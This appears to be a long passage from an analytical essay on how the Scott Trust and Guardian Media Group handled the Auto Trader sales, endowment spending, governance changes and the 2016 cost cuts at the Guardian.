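The model was the Wellcome Trust, which pays for medical research. Henry Wellcome died in 1936, the year of the first Scott Trust deed, and left the trust his drug company. For fifty years the trust depended on that one company's profits. In 1986 the trustees floated a quarter of the company, and by 1995 they had sold most of their shares and had £6.8bn to invest elsewhere. By September 2009 this had grown to about £13bn, and the trust was giving away about £600m a year, or almost 5% of the fund.

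Prospect calculated that if GMG had put £1bn into an index of British shares in March 2007, it would still have had about £900m in June 2010, after the worst financial crisis in decades. Drawing 5% a year would have given the Guardian £45m, more than the £38m a year it had been using. GMG's actual assets were worth an estimated £940m, slightly more than the index investment would have been. But 58% of the original £1bn had gone into two indebted companies, and all the cash they produced went to their lenders, leaving none for the newspapers. Apax had put only about 4% of its investors' money into the same two companies.

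The 5% draw was optimistic. If the fund earned 3% a year after inflation, £900m would support only £27m a year permanently. Drawing £45m a year would use it up in about 31 years, though that would still have given the newspapers a long time to find new income.

Prospect also called the Scott Trust "a charitable organisation", as did City A.M. four years later. The Trust has never been a charity, and by 2010 it was an ordinary company for tax purposes. The mistake is understandable, because the Trust also ran a charitable foundation that trained journalists and supported press freedom abroad. But it weakens the comparison, because a fund belonging to the Scott Trust or GMG lacks the general exemption that lets a charity like the Wellcome Trust pay almost no tax on its investments. Prospect did concede that tax and legal complications would have made an endowment hard to set up in 2007.

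McCall replied to Prospect that GMG was not naive about private equity, having worked with BC Partners since 1998. She said Apax's ownership had let Trader Media invest more in its website than it could have on the stock market. She also said the write-downs had no effect on cash and did not reflect the "intrinsic value" of the businesses.

The last reply is incomplete. A write-down uses no cash, but GMG had already spent £308m in cash on Emap, money it could have put into assets that paid an income. Her point about investment has held up better. Outside shareholders often dislike a company that gives up profit today to rebuild its business, and Trader Media's operating profit fell from £104.6m to £90.4m in the year of the sale while it reorganised and spent heavily on marketing. Nobody can know whether a listed Auto Trader would have managed the change as well. BC Partners and GMG had already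 completed much of it before Apax invested.

Prospect turned out to be wrong about Auto Trader. By GMG's count, it had received more than £1.4bn from Trader Media between 2007 and 2014, including dividends, whereas selling everything in 2007 would have raised £1bn. The half that it kept was worth about £285m in 2007, and GMG sold it within seven years for £619m, a return of about 12% a year excluding dividends. The rest of Prospect's criticism stands, because the new investments that GMG chose in the name of diversification (Emap, radio and property) were all British media or advertising businesses bought near the top of the market.

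Prospect suggested that managers' self-interest was a reason for the choice. With a plain endowment, GMG would have shrunk to a newspaper publisher and some of its managers would have lost their jobs. Instead, McCall chaired the boards of two large companies as well as running GMG. There is no proof that this influenced anyone, and the boards of GMG and the Scott Trust both approved the strategy. Even so, the people who advise an owner on how to invest its money should not be the ones who will run what it buys.

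The strategy was also awkward for the journalists. Prospect named Will Hutton and Larry Elliott, who were both Scott Trust trustees at the time, as leading critics of the kind of financial engineering that GMG was now profiting from. Liz Forgan, the Trust's chair, acknowledged in 2008 that the partnership with Apax had caused lively debate within the group. Hutton and Elliott kept criticising high finance in print, so there is little reason to think the investment silenced them, but the paper's opponents could now easily accuse it of hypocrisy.

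### The 2014 sale and the tax on it

Apax tried to buy the other half of Trader Media some time before it succeeded. Unquote's *GMG shelves Trader Media Group deal* reported that those talks ended because GMG thought the offers too low, and that Apax's bid valued the whole company at £1.2bn. GMG gained a great deal by refusing that bid. In January 2014 the two sides agreed on a price that valued the company at £1.75bn, again including debt, according to Murray (2014) in *Apax takes full control of Trader Media*.

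Allen reported in *Guardian sells off the rest of Auto Trader to Apax Partners* that the price had taken more than a year to settle. An insider at the Guardian told him that Apax had made the approach, and that GMG preferred guaranteed money to the possibility of higher earnings later. GMG could have carried on for about six years without selling, since it had £253.7m in cash and investments the year before and its operations used £40.4m in 2013/14.

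The sale closed in March and brought in £619m. With the earlier fund and other cash, this gave GMG £842.7m, according to Press Gazette's *Guardian losses flat year on year at £30.6m*. Forgan said the Guardian's contribution to debate was now "secure for generations to come" (InPublishing's *Guardian announces completion of £619m Trader Media disposal*). The Independent expected the money to last a decade. At a real return of 3%, the fund could provide about £25m a year indefinitely, enough to cover the £20m loss that managers were aiming for but not the papers' existing £30.6m loss. Forgan's claim therefore depended on the Guardian cutting its losses by nearly a fifth and keeping them at that level.

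GMG's chief executive, Andrew Miller, also received about £1.4m from the sale because he had once been Trader Media's finance director. There is no sign that this affected the price or the timing. But he negotiated for an owner that takes no profit, and he stood to make more from the sale than the editor earned in nearly three years.

GMG paid no tax on the £619m. A spokesperson told Press Gazette that the "substantial shareholding exemption" applied automatically. Under this rule, a company pays no tax on its gain from selling shares in a trading company if it has held a stake of broadly 10% or more for a year. The same rule saved GMG £98.4m in 2007. The 2014 saving was at most about £142m, which is what GMG would have owed at that year's 23% tax rate if the entire £619m had counted as a gain.

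Critics called this hypocritical, because the Guardian had campaigned against tax avoidance by large companies. The charge is weak as it applies to the exemption itself, because Parliament created the rule for all companies and GMG did not have to arrange its affairs in an unusual way to qualify. A newspaper may reasonably object to a rule that covers it, although readers may fairly expect it to mention that it is covered.

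Prospect's complaint about Trader Media's interest payments was more serious. GMG and Apax had put part of their money into the company as loans instead of shares. Interest is a business cost, so paying the owners interest reduced the company's taxable profit, while paying them dividends would not have. In 2014 GMG received £306.6m for its shares and £310.2m in repaid loans and interest. GMG had to count the interest as income, but it could presumably set the newspapers' losses against it. The Scott Trust group paid £0.1m in income tax both that year and the year before. This use of loans was legal and common among private equity firms, but unlike the exemption, it was a choice.

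### How much GMG gave up

Auto Trader floated on the London Stock Exchange in March 2015, a year after GMG had sold its 50.1% stake, at a price that valued all the company's shares at about £2.35bn. GMG's stake would have been worth £1.18bn, almost twice what GMG had received for it. Eleven months later Apax sold 23.3% of the company for £853m, according to *Private equity group Apax sells (almost) its last Auto Trader stake* (Brown, 2016). At that price all the shares were worth about £3.7bn.

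The money from the 2014 sale was earning something in the meantime. The Scott Trust's main fund returned 6.3% a year, before inflation, from 2008 to March 2018. If the £619m had grown at that rate throughout, the comparison would be roughly as follows:

| | Value of all Auto Trader's shares | Value of 50.1% | £619m invested at 6.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | £2.35bn | £1.18bn | £0.66bn |
| February 2016 | £3.7bn | £1.8bn | £0.70bn |
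| Mid-2025 | about £7bn | about £3.5bn | £1.2bn |

These figures assume that GMG's percentage stayed the same and that the company's debt was about what it would have been without the sale to Apax. They leave out Auto Trader's dividends, so they understate what GMG gave up. A 50.1% stake is worth £501m for each £1bn of Auto Trader's market value, which changes daily. To match £619m invested at 6.3% until the end of 2026, the stake would have to be worth about £1.35bn, which requires a market value of £2.7bn. Unless Auto Trader's value has fallen below that, keeping the stake would have made the Trust richer.

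Brown reported that Apax made 4.8 times its money, but that return probably depended on borrowing, so the Guardian could not necessarily have matched it. Apax had received £1.7bn by February 2016, and dividing this by 4.8 gives an investment of about £354m. But Apax paid £284m in 2007 and GMG received £619m in 2014, a total of £903m. Trader Media or its new holding companies probably borrowed most of the money for the 2014 purchase, so it did not count as Apax's own. Without borrowing, Apax would have made less than twice its money. If GMG had kept its stake, the stake would have been worth about three times the sale price by early 2016, without any new debt.

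GMG's directors could not have known this in January 2014, but Apax's offer was a warning. Apax had owned half the company for nearly seven years and knew its accounts as well as GMG did, so if it wanted to buy more, it probably expected the price to rise. GMG could have sold half its stake and kept the rest, a quarter of the company, for a flotation. It would have received about £310m immediately, enough with its existing cash to cover more than ten years at the current rate of spending. By February 2016 the quarter it kept would have been worth about £900m.

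### Relying on one company

Even so, selling was defensible, because the Guardian had more to lose from a fall in Auto Trader's value than to gain from a rise. The stake made up nearly three-quarters of GMG's £842.7m. If GMG had kept it and its value had halved, the sustainable draw on everything GMG owned would have fallen from £25m to £16m, too little to cover even the £20m loss the newspapers had set as a target. If its value had doubled, the sustainable draw would have risen to £44m, which would have paid for more journalism but wasn't needed for the paper to survive. The Scott Trust, whose main duty is to keep the Guardian alive, had good reason to refuse that bet at even odds, though a private investor with other income might have taken it.

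The same reasoning would apply more strongly to an AI developer that tried to pay for a pause with its own shares, because they would probably fall as soon as it announced the pause. Auto Trader's value did not depend on what the Guardian published.

GMG had also seen a dominant business of its own lose value quickly. In February 2010 it sold its regional newspapers, including the Manchester Evening News, to the publisher Trinity Mirror for £45m. Only £7m of this was cash, and most of the rest was Trinity Mirror's agreement to release GMG from a long printing contract. The papers had made an operating profit of £19.4m in 2006/07 and £14.3m in 2007/08, so the cash was about half of their 2007/08 profit. Car advertising had fallen by 15.5% in 2007/08 alone, as dealers moved to websites like Auto Trader.

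GMG may have sold too cheaply here as well. Trinity Mirror's *Annual Report & Accounts 2010* (2011) called the purchase "very successful", with strong profits in its first year. But no plausible sale price would have let the papers usefully support the Guardian again. In the 1960s, when the Guardian depended on the Evening News's profits, there was no obvious reason to think the Evening News would lose its advertisers.

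## 2008 onward: A limited company replaces the trust

On 8 October 2008, while GMG was spending the money from the 2007 Trader Media deal, the trustees announced that a new company, The Scott Trust Limited, would take over their shares in GMG and that the old trust would end. According to Ponsford (2008), in *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years*, they chose a company because it can last indefinitely, whereas a trust that is not a charity has a limited life. They also wanted to remove "the hypothetical risk" that a change in inheritance tax law might threaten the Guardian's independence.

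Neither danger was close, since the old trust could have run for up to 22 more years. But the Trust had narrowly escaped a new tax in 1975, and waiting would have exposed it to tax changes in another two decades of Budgets. As the end date approached, anyone hoping to buy the Guardian would also have known when the trustees had to give it up.

The change took about two weeks. According to Companies House's *Filing history for THE SCOTT TRUST LIMITED (06706464)*, the company began on 24 September under the placeholder name Scott Place 1001 Limited, issued 999 of its 1,000 shares on 1 October and took its present name two days later. The nine trustees transferred their GMG shares to it and became its directors, with Liz Forgan as chair.

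### What the company form changed

A company owns its property itself, so the Trust no longer needed beneficiaries and the rule against perpetuities no longer applied. The Scott Trust Limited will exist until someone winds it up.

The Trust's constitution also forbids it to pay dividends, so what the Inland Revenue once called a whim is now required. The ban covers only payments out of the Trust, so GMG and the endowment company can still pay money to it.

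If the company closes, any assets left after it pays its debts must go to "some other entity which has a similar purpose". The trustees did not name one in their statement, so the directors at the time would presumably choose it, and they could disagree about which organisations are similar to the Guardian.

Unlike the 1992 statement, the purpose in the constitution does not mention profit-seeking, efficient management or party affiliation. It brings back the word "heretofore", which tells the directors to consider how their predecessors pursued the same aim. It also requires them to preserve the Guardian's financial position as well as its editorial independence, so a board that carelessly ran down the fund would fail in its purpose even if it never interfered with a story. The main purpose covers only the Guardian, and the Observer had no equivalent guarantee when the board agreed to sell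 it in 2024.

### Who holds the shares

Five directors each hold 200 shares with a face value of £50,000, which together make up all the shares, according to the Scott Trust accounts for 2024/25. They hold them "on a non-beneficial basis" and can take neither dividends nor a share of the assets if the company closes. An ordinary shareholder with a fifth of the company would have had a stake worth about £248m on paper, based on the group's net assets of £1,238.5m. A director who leaves the board must immediately pass the shares to another director.

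This solved the problem of death duties, which had troubled the family since 1932. If one of the five directors died, their estate would contain nothing of value from the Trust, and another director would take over the shares.

The trustees slightly overstated their case in 2008 when they promised that "no individual can ever personally benefit from the arrangements". In 2024/25 the Trust paid its directors £214,000 in fees, not counting the editor's salary, and most received £14,000 each. The group also paid £92,000 to five directors for other services. These sums are small for a group of this size, and the accounts disclose them. But the promise holds only for ownership, and the directors have a modest financial reason to keep their seats.

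### Whether the purpose can change

The 2008 statement also claimed that the purpose "cannot be altered or amended". Under current company law that is wrong.

A British company can normally change its articles, the main part of its constitution, by a special resolution, which needs at least 75% of the shareholders' votes. With five equal shareholders, that means four of them. Section 22 of the Companies Act 2006 lets a company entrench chosen articles by setting a stricter test for changing them. Under the same section, however, entrenchment never prevents a change that every shareholder agrees to. The five shareholders could therefore rewrite the Trust's purpose if they all agreed, however strictly its lawyers had drafted it.

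The claim may have been closer to the truth when the trustees made it. The Companies Act 1985, still partly in force in 2008, let a company put certain clauses in its memorandum, a separate founding document, and forbid any change to them. In October 2009 the new Act turned such clauses into articles, and the unanimity rule has applied to them since.

Unanimity is a weaker safeguard when the voters can be replaced. Under section 168 of the 2006 Act, a simple majority of shareholders' votes can remove a director. If three of the five wanted to change the purpose and two refused, the three could remove the other two from the board, unless the articles give a threatened director extra votes. The shares would then pass to other directors, who might be more willing. The purpose therefore depends on the good faith of three people rather than five. Such a removal is unlikely, though, because the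 ousted directors could go to court and the fight would be very public in a company full of journalists.

A gradual change in how directors interpret the purpose is more likely than an open attempt to rewrite it. Without changing the wording, they could decide in good faith that editorial independence requires a merger, much as Laurence Scott did in 1966.

It is also hard to see who could take the directors to court. By law, directors must follow the company's constitution and, if the company exists for a purpose other than benefiting its shareholders, promote that purpose instead. But they owe these duties to the company, so normally only the company or a shareholder can sue over a breach, and here all the shareholders are directors. The old trust had beneficiaries who could in theory have sued. None seems to have done so, so losing that option in 2008 probably made little practical difference.

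### Who decides what

For its first decade the company had no single document dividing the work between its boards. The Scott Trust adopted a Governance Framework in June 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The main decisions work like this:

| Decision | Who proposes or advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| What the Guardian publishes | | Editor-in-chief |
| Appointing or removing the editor-in-chief | | Trust board |
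| Budget and three-year plan | Chief executive and editor, then GMG board | Trust board |
| Appointing GMG's chief executive | GMG nominations committee, consulting the editor and the Trust's chair | GMG board |
| New Trust directors | Trust nominations committee | Trust board |
| Chair of the Trust | Appointment committee, after advertising the post | 75% of Trust directors, including the editor |
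| Selling all or a significant part of the Guardian, merging, or materially changing its business or financial model | | 75% of Trust directors |

The Trust relies mainly on its choice of editor to protect the journalism. The editor does not agree targets with the board, which only "notes" her objectives each year. The board can dismiss her, for example if it thinks she is not achieving the Trust's purpose. That is a looser test than in 1992, when the Trust reserved dismissal for extreme circumstances.

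The editor has some protection in return. She is a director, and the wording on the chair's appointment appears to let her veto the person who would lead any move against her. In 2016, before the framework existed, Katharine Viner was one of several board members whose opposition kept Alan Rusbridger from becoming chair, according to The Irish Times' *Why Alan Rusbridger had no choice but to quit The Guardian*.

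The 75% rule is in the articles as well as the framework, so the boards cannot drop it by agreement among themselves. In March 2025 the Trust had 12 directors, so nine would have had to approve a sale of the Guardian and any four could have blocked it. The rule also requires approval before the company takes "any steps" towards a merger, so it would have applied to Laurence Scott's talks about The Times.

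The rule does not mention the size of the draw, so a simple majority can presumably approve a budget that takes far more from the endowment than the endowment earns. Neither the framework nor the purpose sets a maximum. Directors who objected could argue that very heavy spending was a material change in the financial model, but the framework does not say how much is "material". The Guardian is therefore much better protected against a sudden sale than against a series of budgets that gradually use up its endowment.

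### A funding request, step by step

If GMG wanted an extra £12m a year for three years to expand its American newsroom, the chief executive and the editor would write the proposal together and take it to the GMG board. The board's approval would be provisional, because a material change to the budget also needs the Trust's consent.

The endowment company's board would then calculate how the spending would affect the fund. In March 2025 the fund was worth £1,246m, so at a real return of 3% the sustainable draw was about £37m. GMG and the Trust together used £29m that year. Another £12m a year would bring the total to £41m, and the fund would slowly shrink. After three years it would be about £37m smaller than without the new spending, which would permanently lower the sustainable draw by about £1.1m a year. The board might reasonably advise that the Guardian could afford this once but should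 not do it regularly.

The Trust's board makes the decision and is not bound by that advice. Its job is to ask how the plan would affect the quality of the journalism and the Guardian's ability to keep going indefinitely. If the board agreed, GMG would get the money and carry out the plan. The endowment's managers would have to keep enough in assets they could sell in time to provide the money.

Three boards would have examined the request, but some people would have seen it more than once. The Scott Trust Endowment's *Performance Report 2024/25* (2025) lists seven board members, three of whom were also directors of the Trust. One of the three, Ole Jacob Sunde, chaired the Trust and was also invited to GMG's board meetings. The editor would have helped to write the request, then considered it as a director of GMG and again as a director of the Trust, although under the framework she is expected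 to leave the room for some discussions.

This overlap keeps today's directors well informed, whereas the trustees of the 1960s failed mainly through ignorance. But it also means that most of the directors have already heard the case for a request before they consider it. Outsiders on the endowment's board help with this. In September 2026 the Trust added an investment manager, Puja Jain, and another experienced investor, Thomas Kyriakoudis, according to InPublishing's *The Scott Trust announces new board appointments*.

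### The 2021 review

Most of this arrangement dates from a review the Trust carried out between April and November 2021. The Trust explained it as a response to success, saying that digital readers had become the largest source of income, that GMG had sold most of its other businesses, and that rules suited to a group of many companies no longer worked for one that mainly published the Guardian. Russell Scott, the family's board member, led the review with three other trustees and two GMG directors.

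The press gave another reason. Annette Thomas, GMG's chief executive since March 2020, left at the end of June 2021, after the review had begun but well before it reached any conclusions. City A.M.'s *Guardian chief executive steps down amid reports of boardroom clashes* repeated a Sunday Telegraph report that she and Viner had clashed over their roles and over how to structure the company. LBC's *Guardian chief quits following review plans into power structure* (2021) also linked her departure to the review. But GMG said that Thomas had supported the review and helped with it, according to MediaPost's *Annette Thomas Is Leaving Post As CEO, Guardian Media Group*. Poor results do not explain her leaving, since she had halved operating losses in her only full year.

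The evidence for a clash is second-hand and comes from a rival newspaper, but the two accounts are compatible. A chief executive could easily want a review of who does what and then dislike where it was heading. Success is also an odd reason to change how responsibilities are divided between a company's two most senior jobs.

The review settled that boundary mostly in the editor's favour. It called the Guardian "an editorially-led organisation" and made the editor solely responsible for the journalism. The chief executive would run the commercial and financial side, and the two would be jointly responsible to the GMG board for carrying out the strategic plan.

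The chief executive also lost the right to vote on the Trust's board. Carolyn McCall had joined the board in the company's first weeks, and the Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* statement for 2020/21 shows that Thomas was a full director who attended all seven meetings. Since the review, the chief executive has attended Trust meetings only by invitation, while the editor sits on both boards. If the two disagree about how much to spend on journalism, only the editor has a vote on the board that decides. That puts the editor further ahead of the business manager than the inch or two C. P. Scott wanted.

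### Moving the endowment

The loss of the chief executive's vote could have weakened financial discipline, but the review also moved the endowment further from GMG. The Trust wanted to use the fund for long-term investment in the Guardian rather than for "meeting short-term funding requirements".

Until then GMG had owned most of the investments, and a committee of the Trust had overseen them. Neil Berkett, who chaired GMG, also chaired this committee until June 2020, so the head of the company that spent the money led the group that recommended how much it should get. Under the review, two Trust directors, Emily Bell and Mary Ann Sieghart, joined the GMG board to give it more experience of news. This made the overlap worse for a time, because Sieghart was still chairing the investment committee. The Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* statement for 2021/22 lists three GMG directors, two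 Trust directors and two outside experts on the committee.

The Trust registered a separate endowment company about a month after approving the review, on 18 January 2022 according to Endole's *The Scott Trust Endowment Limited*. Up to two non-executive directors of GMG may attend the endowment company's board meetings but cannot vote.

The transfer shows up in the Trust's own accounts, which treat it separately from its subsidiaries. In April 2023 the Trust had net assets of £1.1m. It then recorded a profit of £1,068.4m for the year, almost certainly because GMG transferred the investments to the Trust, which put them into the new company. The group as a whole had not earned this money that year and was no richer for it.

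The move probably also made the fund safer from GMG's creditors. While GMG held the investments, someone who won a very large claim against it could have collected from them. A company is not normally liable for the debts of another company with the same owner, so after the move such a creditor could generally collect only from GMG's own assets, unless the endowment company had guaranteed the debt.

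### Who can remove the directors

Nobody outside the Trust, including the Guardian's readers and staff, can remove its directors, except a court that disqualifies them. The directors choose their own successors, and five of them are the only shareholders. By contrast, investors in a listed company can vote out a board that loses money year after year, and a regulator can step in when a charity's trustees misbehave.

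The law requires the Trust to publish audited accounts, and Companies House's *Company Overview for THE SCOTT TRUST LIMITED (06706464)* gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the accounts to March 2026. The Trust's accounts include the size of the fund, GMG's cash outflow and each director's pay, which makes it hard to hide large losses or private enrichment. But they appear months after decisions are made and contain little about the arguments behind those decisions or how anyone voted.

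The board also includes a serving Guardian journalist. The Trust appoints the journalist for no more than five years, after an indicative staff vote, and the journalist has the same vote as any other director. But under the framework, the journalist does not represent the staff and must keep board matters confidential. The journalist also works for the editor, who is on the board too, which must make it harder to oppose her. Having a journalist on the board did not give the staff a way to stop the sale of the Observer.

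Term limits have had a more visible effect. Most directors may serve two terms of five years, and a longer stay requires exceptional circumstances and the votes of 75% of the other directors. The chair may serve up to 15 years on the board, and a member of the Scott family up to 20. Stuart Proffitt, Vivian Schiller and Russell Scott joined in September 2015. Proffitt and Schiller left after ten years, while Scott stayed on under the family exception. Regular departures stop a small group from holding power for decades, as Laurence Scott did. But the remaining directors choose the replacements, so a board with a mistaken idea can appoint people who share it.

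Readers have some power outside these rules. Digital readers provided £107.3m in 2024/25, and losing a large part of that would force the board to act. This is a real check on the board, but it is also commercial pressure, and readers can stop paying over an unpopular story as readily as over a bad financial decision.

The lack of outside control is partly deliberate. Anyone with the power to dismiss the directors could use it to influence the newspaper. In 2005 Parliament had introduced the community interest company, which must by law keep its assets for its purpose and has a regulator who can remove directors. A newspaper that criticises governments has good reason to avoid giving a public official that power, and the limits on such companies' political activity would have been another difficulty.

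But the Trust could let an outsider defend the purpose without letting them choose the directors. It could entrench the purpose so that only a unanimous shareholder vote could change it, and give one share to an independent body, such as a university or a press-freedom charity. The five directors could then no longer rewrite the purpose on their own, even by removing a colleague who disagreed. The outside shareholder might also be able to sue if the board ignored the purpose. With one vote in a thousand, it would have almost no influence over who sat on the board, and none over what the Guardian published.

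## 2014–2019: Losses outrun the fund and costs are cut

Less than two years after Liz Forgan said the Auto Trader sale had made the Guardian's contribution "secure for generations to come", GMG announced that it would have to cut a fifth of its costs. The fund was worth £838.3m at the end of March 2015. *Guardian News and Media to slash £54m from annual budget* (Ponsford, 2016) reports that it had fallen to £735m by late January 2016, while other reports give £740m.

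A spokesperson told Ponsford that the cash outflow for the full year would be about £80m, and put the rest of the fall down to changes in the market value of the investments and other factors. Stephen Glover, a journalist at the Daily Mail, went further in Prospect's *Who guards the Guardian?* (2016) and wrote that the fall largely reflected market conditions. The Scott Trust's accounts for the year to 3 April 2016 do not support him:

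| | £m |
|---|---|
| Fund at the end of March 2015 | 838 |
| Cash spent on operations, equipment, software and leases | −88 |
| Cash from selling stakes in other companies | +38 |
| Loss on investments | −23 |
| Fund at the start of April 2016 | 765 |

The closing balance comes from Press Gazette's *Guardian cuts losses by a third and boosts endowment fund*. The investment loss is approximate because it is the part of the fund's decline that spending doesn't account for. Spending still reduced the fund by nearly four times as much as investment losses did.

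In the previous year, investment gains had largely offset the cash used by operations. Operations used £54.9m in 2014/15, up from £40.5m, according to The Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2015* (2015), but the investments grew by about as much as operations used, so the fund shrank by only £4m. GMG reported a £19.1m loss for the newspapers, the lowest in a decade. (The BBC later gave £34m for the same year, presumably on a different definition.) Neither the reported loss nor the size of the fund showed a problem, but operations were using more than twice the cash that the fund could provide permanently at a real return of 3%.

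### What the money went on

GMG spent much of the money on staff, hiring 479 people in three years and bringing the total to nearly 2,000. It also expanded its offices in New York and Washington and opened one in San Francisco and three in Australia. It planned to turn an old railway building near its London headquarters into an events venue, but dropped the plan in March 2016.

The Drum's *Guardian losses remain unchanged at £20m in the year to 29 March* (2015) reported that GMG called its losses an investment in the future and thought they would probably grow before the strategy paid off.

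Glover also blamed older decisions, especially the £80m spent from 2005 on presses for the "Berliner" format, a page size between broadsheet and tabloid that almost no other British paper used. Alan Rusbridger, the editor at the time, replied in Prospect (2016) that the old printing contract was running out, that the paper needed colour, and that the other options would have cost no less. GMG had bought the presses a decade earlier, so they cannot account for much of the 2015/16 outflow. But the format did cost more to print, and a later switch to tabloid saved several million pounds in a year.

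GMG had budgeted for more than £100m of digital revenue in 2015/16. It received £81.9m, slightly less than the year before (Ponsford, 2016, *Guardian financial results*). Print advertising fell by 15%, according to City A.M.'s *Guardian newspaper losses accelerate amid industry's advertising struggles*. The whole industry had the same trouble, because Google and Facebook were taking almost all the growth in digital advertising. Rusbridger said the £100m still looked achievable when he left in the summer of 2015, but that everything had changed within six months.

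The shortfall in digital revenue explains only part of the gap. Even if GMG had earned the missing £18m or so at no extra cost, the outflow would still have been nearly £70m, almost three times the sustainable draw. The advertising slump made the overspending worse and much harder to ignore, but GMG's costs were already too high.

### How long the money would have lasted

GMG later put its cash outflow for 2015/16 at £86m, according to InPublishing's *Guardian announces outcome of three year turnaround strategy*. At a real return of 3%, a fund of £740m can sustain spending of about £22m a year. By the runway formula, drawing £86m a year would have emptied it in about ten years. Costs were still rising. BBC's *Guardian records first operating profit since 1998* reported an internal forecast that, without cuts, losses including capital spending would have passed £110m, a rate that would have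 emptied the fund in less than eight years.

These estimates leave out GMG's stake in Ascential (formerly Emap), which it sold the following year for £239m. Adding the proceeds to the fund extends the ten years to about 14, so the Guardian was in no danger of closing soon.

Waiting would still have been expensive. Three more years at £86m would have cut the fund to about £540m and the sustainable draw to £16m. Even if the Guardian had then balanced its books, it would have had a quarter less to draw from the fund every year afterwards. Overspending permanently reduces the sustainable draw from the first year, well before the fund reaches the end of its runway.

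### The three-year plan

Katharine Viner and David Pemsel, who had taken over as editor and chief executive in 2015, published a plan on 25 January 2016 to cut annual costs of £268m by 20%, or about £54m, and break even at the operating level by 2018/19. They also hoped to double reader revenue from £30m to £60m, according to Nieman Lab's *As the Guardian cuts 50m it plans to build on its membership* (2016).

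In March they announced that they would cut 310 jobs in Britain, 18% of the workforce there, though about 60 of the posts were already vacant. By 2019, 450 positions had gone, 120 of them in editorial. The BBC reported that everyone who left did so voluntarily, though some were gently encouraged to leave.

The results came in close to plan. The losses for the first three years below are from The Drum (2018):

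| Year | Operating result of the news business, £m | GMG cash outflow, £m |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | −57 | 86 |
| 2016/17 | −38 | about 100 |
| 2017/18 | −19 | 36 |
| 2018/19 | +0.8 | 29 |

The outflow for 2016/17 is calculated from the Scott Trust's accounts in the same way as the £88m above. It was higher than in the crisis year before, although 2016/17 was the first full year of cost-cutting and the operating loss fell by a third. Lease payments rose from £8m to £31m, probably because GMG paid some leases off early, since its total borrowings fell by about the same amount. GMG also seems to have paid redundancy money that it had counted as a cost the year before.

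The "break-even" operating result excluded redundancy costs, new equipment and software, and the running costs of the wider group, so GMG still used £29m of cash in the year it announced a profit. The BBC pointed out that the Guardian would still be making a loss if it counted these costs. But for an owner with an endowment, it is more useful to ask whether the fund's returns can cover the outflow. At a real return of 3%, the £1.01bn that the Trust held in March 2018 could provide about £30m a year, slightly more than GMG used.

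Most of the improvement came from lower costs. Between 2015/16 and 2018/19 the group's underlying loss fell by about £59m, from £62.6m (InPublishing) to £3.7m (Newsworks, a newspaper marketing body). Revenue rose by £15m over the same period, so cost cuts account for roughly three-quarters of the change. The revenue rise understates what readers contributed, because without their money revenue would have fallen as print declined.

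### Asking readers to pay

The Guardian had started a membership scheme in September 2014, with paid tiers from £5 to £60 a month that mostly offered access to events. It brought in less than GMG had hoped. The obvious alternative was a paywall, which lets only subscribers read the articles. Glover pointed to The Times, which had introduced one in 2010. Since then, The Times had lost about a fifth of its print sales, compared with about two-fifths for the Guardian, and The Times was said to be roughly breaking even.

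Rusbridger doubted the comparison with the Times. The Times shared printing, legal and advertising costs with Rupert Murdoch's other papers, so outsiders could not tell whether it made a profit. It had only 147,000 digital subscribers, all in Britain. A third of the Guardian's readers were in the United States, where he thought a paper behind a paywall could hardly have grown.

Viner ordered a study of a paywall but chose voluntary payments. In the spring of 2016 the Guardian tested short appeals at the end of its articles on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. Critics called the appeals a begging bowl, but readers gave money immediately. The Guardian set up a team to find out what made people pay. Australians tended to give a regular amount, while Americans were more likely to give in response to a particular story, especially one about the environment. According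 to Newsworks, by 2019 the Guardian had 655,000 monthly paying supporters, including subscribers and members, and another 300,000 people had made a single payment in the past year.

The January plan had relied on a relaunched membership scheme, perhaps with extra articles for members. The successful appeals to readers came later, from an experiment. If the Guardian had needed to break even within a year, it would probably have put up a paywall or cut far more jobs before it could find out that readers would pay for journalism they could read for free.

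### Rusbridger withdraws

In late 2014 the Trust chose Rusbridger to succeed Forgan as its chair in September 2016. By the spring of 2016, many people at the Guardian blamed him for the losses. The Trust's board met in May and could not agree on what to do. On 13 May he withdrew and turned down an offer to stay on the board without chairing it. Alex Graham, an existing director, became chair instead.

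The case against making Rusbridger chair was partly about his record. Executives told Glover, a journalist from a rival paper, that Rusbridger's philosophy was "spend, spend and spend" and that he could always get the Trust to do what he wanted. They spoke anonymously, and some may have been partly responsible for the losses themselves. A better argument, whoever was to blame, is that as chair he would have overseen Viner and Pemsel while they dismantled much of what he had built. He would also have had the right to attend GMG's board meetings. For much the same reason, the code for British listed companies strongly discourages a chief executive from returning as chair, and Glover thought Rusbridger had in effect been chief executive.

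His defenders replied that he had not acted alone. Press Gazette counted at least 30 board members who had approved the expansion, many of them still in their posts and apparently willing to let him take the blame. About half of the new staff worked on the commercial side, and Ingram (2016), in *Is the Guardian's Former Editor To Blame For Its Financial Woes?*, wrote that Pemsel himself had hired them. ProMarket (2016), a University of Chicago publication, added that GMG had published its losses for years without anyone questioning the editor's leadership.

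Rusbridger made the point more politely in his letter to staff. He quoted Neil Berkett, GMG's chair, who had praised the Guardian's "secure finances" when welcoming Rusbridger's appointment in 2014. Rusbridger called the gap between that view and the present one "a measure of how much the world has changed" (The Independent's *Alan Rusbridger's resignation letter in full*).

In his reply to Glover, he said that the boards of the Trust, GMG and the news business had vetted every big decision. He was right that the responsibility was shared, but as the New Statesman noted, he sat on all three boards. The proposals he championed therefore had less independent scrutiny than approval by three boards suggests.

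His financial defence was weaker. He argued that most endowments can spend 4% to 5% of their value each year. For a fund of £838m, that is £34m to £42m, but GMG used £86m, or about 10%. Its spending had already exceeded his limit in 2014/15, before the advertising market declined. He knew that the fund could not be spent freely, since he told ProMarket that the money had "got to last in perpetuity, so there's less money than we think".

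### Why GMG kept ready cash

The Trust had meanwhile changed how it held the money. By 2017 it had separate funds for short- and medium-term spending, so that GMG would not have to draw on the long-term investments as it had after 2008. The Scott Trust's report on the endowment shows how it divided the money at the end of March 2018:

| Part of the fund | £m | Held in | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
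| Long-term | 784.7 | Mostly shares, private companies and hedge funds | Growth |
| Medium-term | 148.4 | Good-quality bonds and money market funds | Spending over the next few years |
| Cash | 39.4 | Cash and money market funds | Immediate spending |
| GMG Ventures | 42.0 | Young media technology companies | Returns and help with GMG's strategy |

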